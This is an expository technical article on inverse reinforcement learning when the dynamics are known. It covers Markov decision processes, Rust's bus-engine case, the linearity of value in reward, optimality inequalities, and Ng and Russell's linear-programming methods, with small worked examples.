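# Inverse reinforcement learning when only the reward function is unknown

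## The problem: inferring a reward from behaviour in a known environment

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a program. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, with higher numbers for situations it wants more. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies the reward function and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible.

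Engineers infer a reward from behaviour when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what a person is optimising when riding a bicycle. Few cyclists could write down the formula. Economists face much the same problem when they estimate people's preferences from their choices. The problem is most tractable when the observer already knows how the environment responds to each action, so that only the reward is unknown.

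### Markov decision processes

Most work on the problem describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choices under uncertainty. For example, Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher had to decide whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. A replacement cost about $8,000 at 1985 prices. Waiting delayed that expense, but running costs and the risk of a breakdown rose with mileage.

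An MDP has five parts, starting with a set of states and a set of actions. For Zurcher, the state is the mileage since the last replacement, and the actions are "keep" and "replace". The third part is the transition dynamics, T(s'|s, a), the probability of each next state s' given the current state s and action a. Replacing an engine resets the mileage to zero, while keeping it adds an amount that varies from month to month. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

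The fourth part is the reward function R, which for Zurcher is the negative of the month's costs. The last is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 today.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. "Replace at 200,000 miles" is a policy. Its value at a state s is the discounted reward that an agent who follows it can expect from s onward:

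V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s, π ]

The action value is the same quantity when the agent first takes some particular action a and follows the policy only afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s, a) V^π(s'), where the sum runs over all next states s'.

In these formulas, the reward depends only on the state. If the action itself costs something, as an overhaul does, R(s, a) replaces R(s).

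A state can offer a good immediate reward and still have low value. For example, a bus with an old engine may cost little to run this month even though an expensive failure is getting closer. A sensible agent therefore chooses actions by value. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest action value under that policy. Given all five parts of an MDP, standard algorithms can compute such a policy.

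### The inverse problem and its origins

In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown and must be inferred from a record of the agent's behaviour. Rust's data contain a small example. Replacing an engine in one of the company's newer buses cost about a quarter more than in a 1975 model, yet Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles and 14.6 months sooner on average. Rust reasoned that the newer buses' operating and maintenance costs presumably rose faster with use. He had no records of those costs, so he relied on Zurcher's decisions and an assumption about how Zurcher made them.

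Russell (1998) posed the general problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. As Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

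The observer needs the agent's sensory inputs to interpret its behaviour. For example, a driver who runs a red light without seeing it has not shown indifference to red lights. In an MDP the agent sees the state directly, so the sensory inputs reduce to a record of the states the agent was in, and the model of the environment is the transition dynamics. The observer then knows every part of the MDP except the reward function R, and looks for an R that explains the behaviour.

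Kalman studied an inverse optimisation problem before Russell did. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), he started from a control law, a fixed rule for steering a system, and looked for all the performance measures under which that law would be optimal. He could analyse the problem completely because he assumed constant linear dynamics, a constant linear control law, measurable state variables, a quadratic loss and a single control variable.

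Rust came to the problem from econometrics. He noted in a footnote that earlier work on maintenance started from an objective and derived the best replacement strategy, whereas his paper solved the "inverse" problem. His version was more ambitious than the one Russell later stated, because he set out to use ten years of monthly data on 104 buses to infer both Zurcher's costs and Zurcher's expectations about how the state would evolve.

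Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for general MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three methods for choosing one. Two need the whole policy, while the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which is what an observer usually has. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the econometric and machine learning literatures and find that they converged on similar mathematics despite independent origins.

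Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, prefers the older term "inverse optimal control" to "inverse reinforcement learning" because a reinforcement learning agent typically does not know the dynamics and has to learn about them by acting. In the inverse problem, as researchers usually set it up, the dynamics are known and the reward is not. This makes it the inverse of optimal control, which is planning in a known environment, and only loosely the inverse of reinforcement learning. "Inverse reinforcement learning" is still the common name.

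### What the observer takes as known

The agent under observation is the demonstrator, though many papers say "expert". In the standard form of the problem, the observer has the following in hand before any inference begins:

- The states and the actions. The observer works with the same states and actions as the demonstrator, and can see which state the demonstrator is in at each step.
- The transition dynamics. The observer knows T, and the demonstrator chose with the same T in mind.
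- The discount factor. The observer knows how steeply the demonstrator marks down the future.
- The behavioural model. The observer knows the rule by which a reward function gives rise to actions. In the simplest version, the demonstrator always takes an optimal action.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) similarly describes the classical setting as having fully known transition probabilities and perfectly observed trajectories. Ramachandran and Amir state two further assumptions about the demonstrator's behaviour. The first is that the demonstrator is not exploring, because a person who tries an unfamiliar restaurant to find out whether it is good reveals little about whether they like it. The second is that the policy stays the same over time, which lets the observer treat each choice as a separate piece of evidence.

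How plausible it is to treat the demonstrator as optimal depends on the case. Rust had a decent argument for treating Zurcher as an optimiser, because Zurcher had more than twenty years of bus maintenance experience to learn from and a job that gave him a reason to get it right. Bagnell, by contrast, thinks it unreasonable to believe that a human teacher is truly an optimal controller for some simple MDP.

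An optimal agent typically has a single best action in each state, so strict optimality cannot explain why two people in the same observed state act differently. Econometricians account for the difference by adding factors that influence the choice and that the agent sees but the observer does not. Ramachandran and Amir instead assume that the demonstrator can make mistakes but is more likely to choose better actions than worse ones.

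Knowing the dynamics lets an observer separate the probability of an outcome from the damage it does. The expected cost of a breakdown is its probability multiplied by its damage, including the goodwill of stranded passengers. Rust had no records of breakdowns in his bus data, so he could not separate these components of Zurcher's operating costs. A superintendent who minimises expected costs will treat a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance alike if their expected costs are the same. An observer who knows the probabilities can divide the expected costs by them to recover the damage, provided that the probabilities are right.

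### Learning the reward and learning to act

People solve the inverse problem for two reasons. The first is to learn the reward itself, which Ramachandran and Amir call reward learning. A biologist may want a model of what an animal is trying to achieve. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of poker, where a program can do better against fallible human opponents if it learns what they care about, including how much they value money and which hands they like.

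The second aim is apprenticeship learning, in which the observer wants to perform the task and treats the reward as a means to that end. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off the things a driver cares about. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of has this aim. Google Maps engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

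The two aims call for different tests of success. The natural test for reward learning is how close the inferred reward comes to the true one. That test is too strict for an apprentice, who can act perfectly well on a reward that differs from the demonstrator's, since many rewards fit the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi point out that counting the states in which the apprentice and the demonstrator act differently is no better, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They recommend measuring the difference between the values of the demonstrator's and the apprentice's policies under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so it is useful mainly in experiments where the researcher chose it.

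The usual argument for inferring a reward, even when the aim is only to act well, is that a reward carries over to new situations better than a policy does. An apprentice could copy what the demonstrator did in each state, but that policy was computed from the reward, the dynamics and the discount factor. When the dynamics change, the policy goes out of date, and it doesn't contain the information needed to revise it. Suppose Madison's buses had moved to hillier routes that wore engines out sooner. A successor who had only copied Zurcher's habits would have kept replacing engines at the old mileage, while one who knew what breakdowns and overhauls cost the company could have used the new failure rates to work out a new threshold. Arora and Doshi credit the point to Russell, and note that even a slight change in the noise of the transitions can make a learned policy unusable while the reward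 remains as good as before.

Economists rely on the same argument. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour offers almost no guide to what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute how the market would respond to other rates, as Rawat and Rust describe. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

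Copying has a second weakness, which appears even when the environment stays the same. Bagnell describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game by predicting a human driver's steering from the screen. Its individual errors were small, but each one moved the car towards parts of the road that the human had seldom visited, where the program had few examples and made further errors. With an error rate of ε over N decisions, the number of mistakes can grow like N²ε, rather than the Nε one would hope for. The program failed three or four times a lap, and more data of the same kind did not fix the problem.

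However, this second weakness is a poor reason to infer rewards, because it has a simpler remedy. When a human supplied corrections for the situations the program itself got into, without anyone inferring a reward, failures fell almost to zero.

The case for inferring a reward is stronger when a task requires long plans. Bagnell's example is Crusher, an off-road robot that typically drove between half a kilometre and ten kilometres between waypoints set by a human. Its existing planner needed a cost for each patch of ground, and the code that assigned those costs had taken more engineering effort than any other single piece. Inverse methods can learn the costs from a human's driving, and the planner can then apply them to terrain the human never crossed. How well it plans there depends on whether the inferred costs are right for that terrain and whether the planner has an accurate model of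 how the robot will move across it.

### The ferry and the footpath

A much smaller problem than bus maintenance shows how these pieces interact. A traveller chooses once between a ferry and a footpath. The ferry always goes to an inn. The footpath leads to town with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise to a swamp.

| Action | Where it leads | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | Inn | 1 | 0.5 |
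| Footpath | Town | q = 0.9 | 1 |
| Footpath | Swamp | 1 − q = 0.1 | x (unknown) |

The traveller knows the swamp's reward, x, which is the only thing the observer doesn't know. There is no discounting, so the value of each action is the expected reward of the place it leads to. x may be any number, including a large negative one. The rewards of the inn and the town give it a scale. When x = 0, the swamp's reward is as far below the inn's as the town's is above it.

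An observer who wants to understand the traveller needs to know x. An observer who will soon face the same fork only needs to know which way to go, and may be able to decide that without determining x exactly. Both have the same evidence, the traveller's choice or a series of such choices, and what they can conclude from it about the swamp depends on the value they assume for q.

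## Why known dynamics make value a linear function of reward

At the fork, the footpath is worth 0.9 + 0.1x, where x is the unknown reward and 0.1 is the probability of ending up in the swamp. This value is linear in x. Value is also linear in reward for problems with thousands of states and no fixed end, as long as the policy and the dynamics stay fixed. The value of the policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights depend only on the dynamics, the policy and the discount factor.

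### From the Bellman equation to a matrix inverse

The Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For a fixed policy π it reads:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T^π(s, s') V^π(s'), where the sum runs over all next states s'.

Here T^π(s, s') is the probability that an agent following π moves from s to s' in one step. If the policy randomises, T^π averages the transition probabilities over its actions: T^π(s, s') = Σ_a π(a|s) T(s'|s, a).

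There is one such equation for each state, so N states give N equations in N unknown values. Write the values as a column V, the rewards as a column R, and the transition probabilities as an N-by-N matrix T^π. The whole system then fits on one line, and ordinary algebra solves it:

V = R + γT^π V

(I − γT^π) V = R

V = (I − γT^π)^(-1) R

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir derive this formula and conclude that, for a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the rewards. If the reward depends on the action as well as the state, the entries of R become R(s, π(s)), as in Choi and Kim's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2011), and the rest of the derivation stays the same.

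The last step needs the inverse to exist, and it does whenever γ is below 1. Each row of T^π consists of probabilities that sum to 1, so multiplying a column by T^π replaces each entry with a weighted average of the column's entries. Averaging cannot increase the largest absolute value in the column, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it. If two columns both solved the system, their difference D would satisfy D = γT^π D. The largest absolute value in D would then be at most γ times itself, so D must be zero. Solutions are therefore unique, and because the matrix is square, it has an inverse and the system has exactly one solution for every R.

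### Each row counts visits

The inverse has a concrete meaning, which comes out when it is expanded as a series:

(I − γT^π)^(-1) = I + γT^π + γ²(T^π)² + γ³(T^π)³ + …

The entry of (T^π)^t in row s and column s' is the probability that an agent who starts in s is in s' after t steps. The corresponding entry of the inverse, (I − γT^π)^{-1}, is therefore the expected number of visits to s', with a visit t steps ahead counted as γ^t. The row for s lists these discounted visit counts for every state, and they are the weights on the rewards in V(s). In reinforcement learning this matrix is called the "successor representation", after Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993). *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that it is related to the "fundamental matrix" in the theory of Markov chains.

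Two states are enough to see it work. In state A, the policy leads the agent to stay or to move to state B, with probability 0.5 each. B is absorbing, so an agent that reaches it never leaves. With γ = 0.9, the matrix I − γT^π has the rows (0.55, −0.45) and (0, 0.1). Its inverse is:

| | Discounted visits to A | Discounted visits to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in A | 1.818 | 8.182 | 10 |
| Start in B | 0 | 10 | 10 |

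So V(A) = 1.818 R(A) + 8.182 R(B), and V(B) = 10 R(B).

Counting by hand gives the same weights. The agent starts in A, which counts as one visit. It is still there after one step with probability 0.5, which adds 0.45 after discounting, and after two steps with probability 0.25, which adds 0.2025. A's weight is therefore 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 + … = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.818. The agent is in exactly one state at every step, so its discounted visits to both states sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and B's weight is the remaining 8.182. By the same argument, the weights in a row sum to 1/(1 − γ) for any policy in any MDP. Turner (2022) uses this fact throughout *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on what optimal policies have in common.

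In V(A), the weight on B's reward is 4.5 times the weight on A's, even though the agent starts in A. If R(B) = 1, V(A) is negative only when R(A) is below −4.5.

The formula can also be solved for the reward, giving R = (I − γT^π)V. In the example, R(A) = 0.55 V(A) − 0.45 V(B) and R(B) = 0.1 V(B). An observer who could see the demonstrator's values would therefore recover the reward exactly. Turner proves that the optimal values and the dynamics are enough, because together they determine an optimal policy, which gives the missing T^π. Real observers see actions instead, and an optimal action shows only that its value is at least as high as that of the alternatives. The ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning therefore comes from inferring values from actions.

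### Value as occupancy times reward

An agent may start in any of several states. Averaging the rows of the inverse, with the starting probabilities as weights, gives a single list of visit counts for the policy as a whole. This list is the policy's occupancy, η, and the policy's expected value is the inner product of occupancy and reward:

value of π = η^π · R = Σ η^π(s) R(s), summed over all states s.

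Some papers multiply the occupancy by (1 − γ) so that it sums to 1. In the two-state example, the agent who starts in A spends 18 per cent of its discounted time in A and 82 per cent in B.

For a given reward, a policy's value depends only on its occupancy vector η, which lists how often the policy visits each state. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) use this in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to restate planning as choosing the occupancy vector that has the largest inner product with the reward vector R. The difference in value between two policies is (η₁ − η₂) · R, so states that both policies visit equally often do not affect the comparison.

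Occupancies also behave simply when an agent mixes policies, although there is a trap. Suppose the agent in A has two reliable actions, "stay" and "leave", and that the 50–50 chance in the example came from its own coin. Four ways of behaving then have these occupancies:

| Behaviour, starting in A | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 |
| Always leave | 1 | 9 |
| Toss a coin once, then always stay or always leave | 5.5 | 4.5 |
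| Toss a coin at every step | 1.818 | 8.182 |

The single toss gives the exact average of the first two rows. Abbeel and Ng use mixtures of this kind, and they specify that the agent draws a policy once at the start and keeps it. Tossing at every step gives a different result, because the first "leave" is final. Its value equals that of a single toss with a one in eleven chance of "always stay".

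An observer can estimate the occupancy of the demonstrator's own policy without knowing the dynamics. Abbeel and Ng do this by averaging discounted counts over the recorded trajectories, cutting each trajectory off once the remaining steps hardly matter. With γ = 0.9, 66 steps are enough to keep the error from the cut below 0.01 for any quantity between 0 and 1. For a policy the demonstrator did not follow, there are no trajectories to count, so the observer needs T to compute the occupancy. The observer needs these other occupancies because explaining a choice means comparing it with what the agent could have done instead.

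### Features are an extra assumption

A reward function on a large state space has too many numbers to estimate one by one. Researchers therefore often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w · φ(s)

In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, one feature could record whether the car has just hit another and another whether it is in the middle lane. The observer knows the features φ and has to find the weights w. Because w does not change along the way, it can come out of the expectation:

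value of π = E[ Σ γ^t w · φ(s_t) ] = w · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted sum of each feature. It can have far fewer entries than an occupancy. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square blocks, with one feature per block. An occupancy on that grid has 16,384 entries, and μ(π) has 64.

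Once the policy and the dynamics are fixed, value is linear in R for any reward function, whatever the agent wants. This does not depend on R being linear in features, although papers often introduce the two formulas together. Writing R as a weighted sum of particular known features is a separate assumption about what the agent wants, and it can be false.

The two-state example shows that value can be linear in reward even when reward is not linear in the observer's features. Suppose the observer assumes that reward is wφ, with a single feature φ(A) = 0.5 and φ(B) = 1. Under the 50–50 policy, the feature expectation from A is 0.5 × 1.818 + 8.182 = 9.091, so the observer calculates V(A) = 9.091w. Now suppose the agent's actual reward is R(A) = 1 and R(B) = 0. Its value from A is 1.818, as the occupancy formula gives, but no w yields this reward because the observer's assumption always makes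 B worth twice as much as A. The assumption is harmless only when there are enough features to express every reward. With one indicator feature per state, for instance, the feature expectations equal the occupancy.

If the features miss part of the reward, the harm depends on how large that part is. Abbeel and Ng write the true reward as w · φ(s) + ε(s), where ε is the part the features miss, and find that their method's shortfall against the demonstrator grows at most in proportion to the largest error in any state. The error contributes η · ε to a policy's value, and because the visit counts in η sum to 1/(1 − γ), this contribution cannot exceed the largest error divided by (1 − γ). An error of 0.01 per state can shift a value by at most 0.1 when γ = 0.9, but by as much as 1 when γ = 0.99, the discount factor used in the grid experiment.

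This guarantee is reassuring when the features are slightly wrong everywhere, but much less so when they are badly wrong somewhere. For example, the features might not mark a swamp. A demonstrator who avoids the swamp has an occupancy near zero there, so the error hardly affects the estimated value of the demonstrator's policy. But it greatly affects the estimated value of a policy that goes straight through the swamp.

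### What is not linear

The result so far concerns a fixed policy. An optimal agent changes its policy when its reward changes, and the best achievable value is not linear in the reward. The agent who can choose between "stay" and "leave" in A has an optimal value of

V*(A) = max{ 10 R(A), R(A) + 9 R(B) }.

When R(B) is fixed at 1 and R(A) is between 0 and 1, the agent leaves A after one visit, so its value rises by 1 per unit of R(A). Once R(A) passes 1, the agent prefers to stay in A for good, and its value rises by 10 per unit. The graph of value against R(A) is therefore two straight lines that meet at R(A) = 1, where the agent switches from leaving to staying.

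Every finite MDP has the same structure, with more pieces. Turner writes the optimal value as the maximum of f · R over a finite set of occupancies f, one for each policy that picks a definite action in each state. There are at most |A|^|S| such policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Each policy contributes one linear function of R, and the optimal value is the highest of them at every point. It is therefore piecewise linear, and it is also convex, which means that the optimal value for an average of two rewards is never above the average of their optimal values. (One corollary in the thesis has "concave", which is a slip: the property it relies on implies convexity.)

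The optimal value is convex in the reward because the best policy for the average of two rewards is also available to an agent with either reward, and that agent does at least as well by choosing the best policy for its own reward. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead proves convexity by induction, showing that each round of value iteration preserves the inequality. Value iteration is the standard algorithm that applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge.

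In the example, suppose that R(B) = 1 and that R(A) is either 0 or 2, with equal probability. An agent that learns R(A) before choosing gets 9 if it is 0 and 20 if it is 2, an average of 14.5. An agent that must choose without knowing R(A) gets 10 on average, whichever action it takes. Learning the reward first therefore raises the average by 4.5, because of the bend in the graph.

Value is not linear in the transition probabilities either, even for a fixed policy. At the fork this is invisible, because the footpath's value, q + (1 − q)x, is a straight line in q for any given x. But that journey has only one uncertain step. When an agent moves repeatedly, the probabilities multiply, and T^π ends up inside the inverse. Let p be the probability of staying in A. The discounted number of visits to A is then 1/(1 − 0.9p):

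| p | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.099 | 8.901 |
| 0.5 | 1.818 | 8.182 |
| 0.7 | 2.703 | 7.297 |
| 0.9 | 5.263 | 4.737 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.9 visits to A. The same increase again, from 0.7 to 0.9, adds almost three times as many.

This matters when p is uncertain. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 and stays the same for the whole journey. The expected number of visits to A is then the average of 1.099 and 5.263, which is 3.181. Plugging in the average probability, 0.5, gives 1.818. An observer who uses the average probability will undervalue the policy if only A carries a reward, and overvalue it if only B does. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an approximate correction that Mannor and colleagues derived in 2007, which depends on how uncertain the transition probabilities are and how they vary together.

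When only the reward is uncertain, the expected value of a fixed policy equals its value under the mean reward, so it is possible to plan with the mean reward.

### What the structure saves

The inverse doesn't depend on the rewards, so computing it once for a policy makes it possible to evaluate that policy under any reward function. Rawat and Rust estimate that solving the linear system takes on the order of |S|³ operations. Multiplying the inverse by a new reward takes about |S|² operations, or |S| if only one starting state matters, since that requires only a single row. For 1,000 states, that is very roughly a billion operations once, then a million or a thousand for each further reward. Inference methods that try many candidate rewards depend on this reduction in computation. Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, for example, moves through the space of rewards in small steps and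 treats the action values as linear in the reward until a step changes the optimal policy.

Animals may also benefit from this separation of dynamics and reward. An animal learns to fear a chamber more readily if it has spent time there before receiving a shock. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2014), in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, reproduced the effect in a simulated agent that learns discounted visit counts as it explores. Because the agent already has the counts when the shock comes, changing one entry in the reward immediately lowers the value of every place from which it expects to return to the site of the shock. The effect shrank when they slowed the learning of the counts to imitate damage to the hippocampus.

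However, each matrix inverse covers only one policy. As *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes, a new reward usually changes the optimal policy, and the old policy's visit counts do not directly give the new one. Inverting a matrix for every policy is impractical, since two actions and 100 states allow more than 10³⁰ policies. The usual alternative is policy iteration, which solves the linear system for the current policy, uses the resulting values to switch to better actions where they exist, and repeats until nothing changes. According to Rawat and Rust, it needs only a few rounds. Treating the reward as the unknown in the same check for better actions gives the inequalities that characterise the rewards under which a policy is optimal.

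A recent line of work, zero-shot reinforcement learning, tries to learn many policies in advance so that a system can act well on any reward supplied after training. In the version that *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes, two neural networks learn to approximate the discounted visits of a family of policies. When given a new reward, the system compresses it into a short vector, which selects a policy without further interaction with the environment.

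The difference between the two kinds of linearity has practical consequences here. Some of these systems rely on a fixed set of features, and *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that they reconstruct a new reward exactly only if it is a weighted sum of those features. Systems that model the visits directly don't have this restriction and can in theory represent any reward function, according to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In practice, the short vector has a limited number of entries, so rewards that compress to the same vector lead to the same behaviour, however much they differ in the states that the compression fails to distinguish.

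## Finding rewards that make the observed policy optimal

Suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and assumes it is optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a set of linear inequalities that a reward satisfies exactly when it makes the policy optimal. The observer can therefore find such rewards without solving the MDP for each of infinitely many candidates to check whether the policy is optimal.

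### The optimality inequalities

The names of actions are arbitrary, so the observer can relabel them in each state and call the demonstrator's choice a₁ everywhere. Let T₁ be the transition matrix of an agent that always takes a₁, and T_a that of an agent that always takes some other action a. (Most papers write P instead of T.)

Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts the proof from single departures. A policy is optimal exactly when no agent can gain by departing from it for one step and then returning to it. If some other policy did better overall, at least one such departure would pay, which is the fact that policy iteration relies on. So in every state s, and for every other action a:

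R(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s, a₁) V(s') ≥ R(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s, a) V(s')

The reward depends only on the state, so R(s) cancels, and so does γ. For all states together, this leaves T₁V ≥ T_aV, where "≥" applies to each entry. Since V = (I − γT₁)^(-1) R, the condition becomes:

(T₁ − T_a)(I − γT₁)^(-1) R ≥ 0, for every action a other than a₁.

With N states and k actions, there are N(k − 1) inequalities to check, so a problem with 100 states and two actions has only 100.

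Each row of the matrix multiplying R shows how many more or fewer discounted visits the agent will make to each state, from the next step on, if it takes a₁ now rather than a. The inequality requires the visits gained to be worth at least as much as the visits lost.

In the two-state example, an agent in A can stay or leave for B. If it always leaves, staying one step longer would replace one visit to B with one visit to A, so the row is (−1, 1) and the inequality reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). If it always stays, the row is (10, −10) and the inequality reduces to R(A) ≥ R(B).

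At the fork, a traveller who takes the footpath reveals that 0.9 R(town) + 0.1 R(swamp) ≥ R(inn). With the known rewards filled in:

0.9 + 0.1x ≥ 0.5, so x ≥ −4.

The ferry reaches the town with probability 0.9 and the swamp with probability 0.1. If a traveller takes it instead of choosing the inn, the swamp's reward, x, must be at least −4. The limit is this low because the swamp is unlikely. At x = −4, the swamp's reward is 4.5 below the inn's and the town's is 0.5 above it, but the town is nine times as likely, so the traveller is indifferent. There is no upper limit on x, so the choice is also consistent with a traveller who prefers the swamp to the town.

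### A cone of feasible rewards

The solutions form a convex cone, since any positive multiple of a solution also satisfies the inequalities, and so does the sum of two solutions. The cone always contains R = 0 and, as Juneja (2020) notes in a review of Ng and Russell's paper, every other constant reward. Every policy is optimal under these rewards because the agent receives the same reward in every state.

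In the footpath example, the observer can rule out R = 0 only because they know the rewards of the inn and the town. Without that knowledge, the traveller's choice would also be consistent with a traveller who doesn't care about anything.

Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes R = 0 but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. As Vaidyanath explains in the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this is because any solution can be scaled down and remain a solution.

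Sometimes constant rewards are the only solutions. For example, an agent might shuttle between two places forever, although it could stay in either. Leaving the first place is optimal only if the second has at least as high a value, and leaving the second is optimal only if the reverse holds. The two values must therefore be equal, and so must the two rewards. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a class of problems in which no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal. When rewards are assigned to states, a non-zero constant reward always makes the policy optimal, so their description fits problems like this one only if "non-zero" is replaced with "non-constant".

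The shuttling agent might simply enjoy travelling, which a reward on states cannot express. A reward that depends on the action as well can explain any policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a formula for all such rewards. The observer chooses any number V(s) for each state and a penalty A(s, a) ≤ 0 for each action, with no penalty for the actions the demonstrator takes. The reward is then

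R(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − γ Σ T(s'|s, a) V(s').

The rewards that make the policy optimal are exactly those given by some choice of V and A. Recent papers call the set of these rewards the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as the set of all objectives that the demonstrator may be optimising.

The same approach works for suboptimal demonstrators if the observer knows the most by which each may fall short. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep the rewards under which no demonstrator exceeds their limit. Suppose two travellers have the same x, and each may fall short of the best choice by up to 0.1. One takes the footpath, so 0.9 + 0.1x ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 and x ≥ −5. The other takes the ferry, so 0.5 ≥ 0.9 + 0.1x − 0.1 and x ≤ −3. Together their choices place x between −5 and −3, whereas a single perfect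 traveller's choice would bound x on only one side.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set of remaining rewards can shrink toward those that make the best policy optimal even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough to rule out the rest. But it is difficult to know how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and an observer who sets one of these shortfalls too low may exclude the true reward. Constant rewards remain feasible however many demonstrators there are, so the observer still needs a way to choose among the feasible rewards.

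### Choosing one reward by linear programming

Ng and Russell's answer was to prefer rewards that make the demonstrator's choices look clearly better than the alternatives. Write F_a for the matrix (T₁ − T_a)(I − γT₁)^(-1). As Komanduru and Honorio present it, the method solves this problem:

maximise Σ_s min_a (F_a R)(s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to F_a R ≥ 0 for every a other than a₁, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every s.

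The first sum adds up, over all states, the gap in action value between the demonstrator's action and the next-best one, leaving out a constant factor of γ. The constraints keep the policy optimal. Doubling all the rewards doubles every gap, so without the bound R_max there would be no maximum. The last term penalises large rewards and tends to leave most states with a reward of zero, which Ng and Russell considered simpler.

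The problem can be written as a linear program even though it has a minimum inside the maximisation. We give each state an extra variable that may not exceed any of that state's gaps, and maximise the sum of these variables. A similar method handles the absolute values. Standard software can then solve the problem efficiently.

Vaidyanath reports that the solution is R = 0 when λ is above a certain threshold, but stays well away from zero when λ is below it. Vaidyanath therefore suggests a λ just under the threshold.

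In the footpath example, the gap is 0.4 + 0.1x, which grows with x. With R_max = 1 and no penalty, the program therefore sets x = 1, which makes the swamp as good as the town. A penalty of λ|x| leaves x at 1 until λ passes 0.1, the probability of reaching the swamp, and then x drops to 0. The program never returns a negative x, whatever the value of λ. Yet a traveller with x = −3 would also take the footpath, whose value would be 0.6. The traveller's behaviour implies only that x ≥ −4. The choice of 1 or 0 comes entirely from the program's objective, which favours large gaps and small rewards.

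Ng and Russell's second algorithm handles state spaces that are too large for a table by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features. It checks the optimality inequalities only at a sample of states because there are infinitely many of them. It also allows violations, since there may be no weights that make the policy optimal. In the algorithm's objective, a violation counts twice as much as a gap of the same size in the observed policy's favor.

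The third algorithm needs only trajectories, but it assumes that the observer can simulate the environment and find an optimal policy for any reward. It starts with one random policy and uses a linear program to find feature weights under which the demonstrator does better than that policy. It then computes the best policy for the new reward, adds it to the list of comparison policies, and looks for weights under which the demonstrator does better than every policy on the list. It repeats these steps until the user is satisfied, which is a vague stopping rule. Parr calls the proposal impractical but an important first step.

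Ng and Russell tried the three algorithms on three small problems, which Shaz-5 reimplemented in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*:

- On a 5 by 5 grid, the agent travels from one corner to the opposite one, and moves in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. Shaz-5 recovered a reward close to the true one.
- In the "mountain car" task, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 per step until it does. The reward that Shaz-5 inferred, built from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, captured the structure of the true one.
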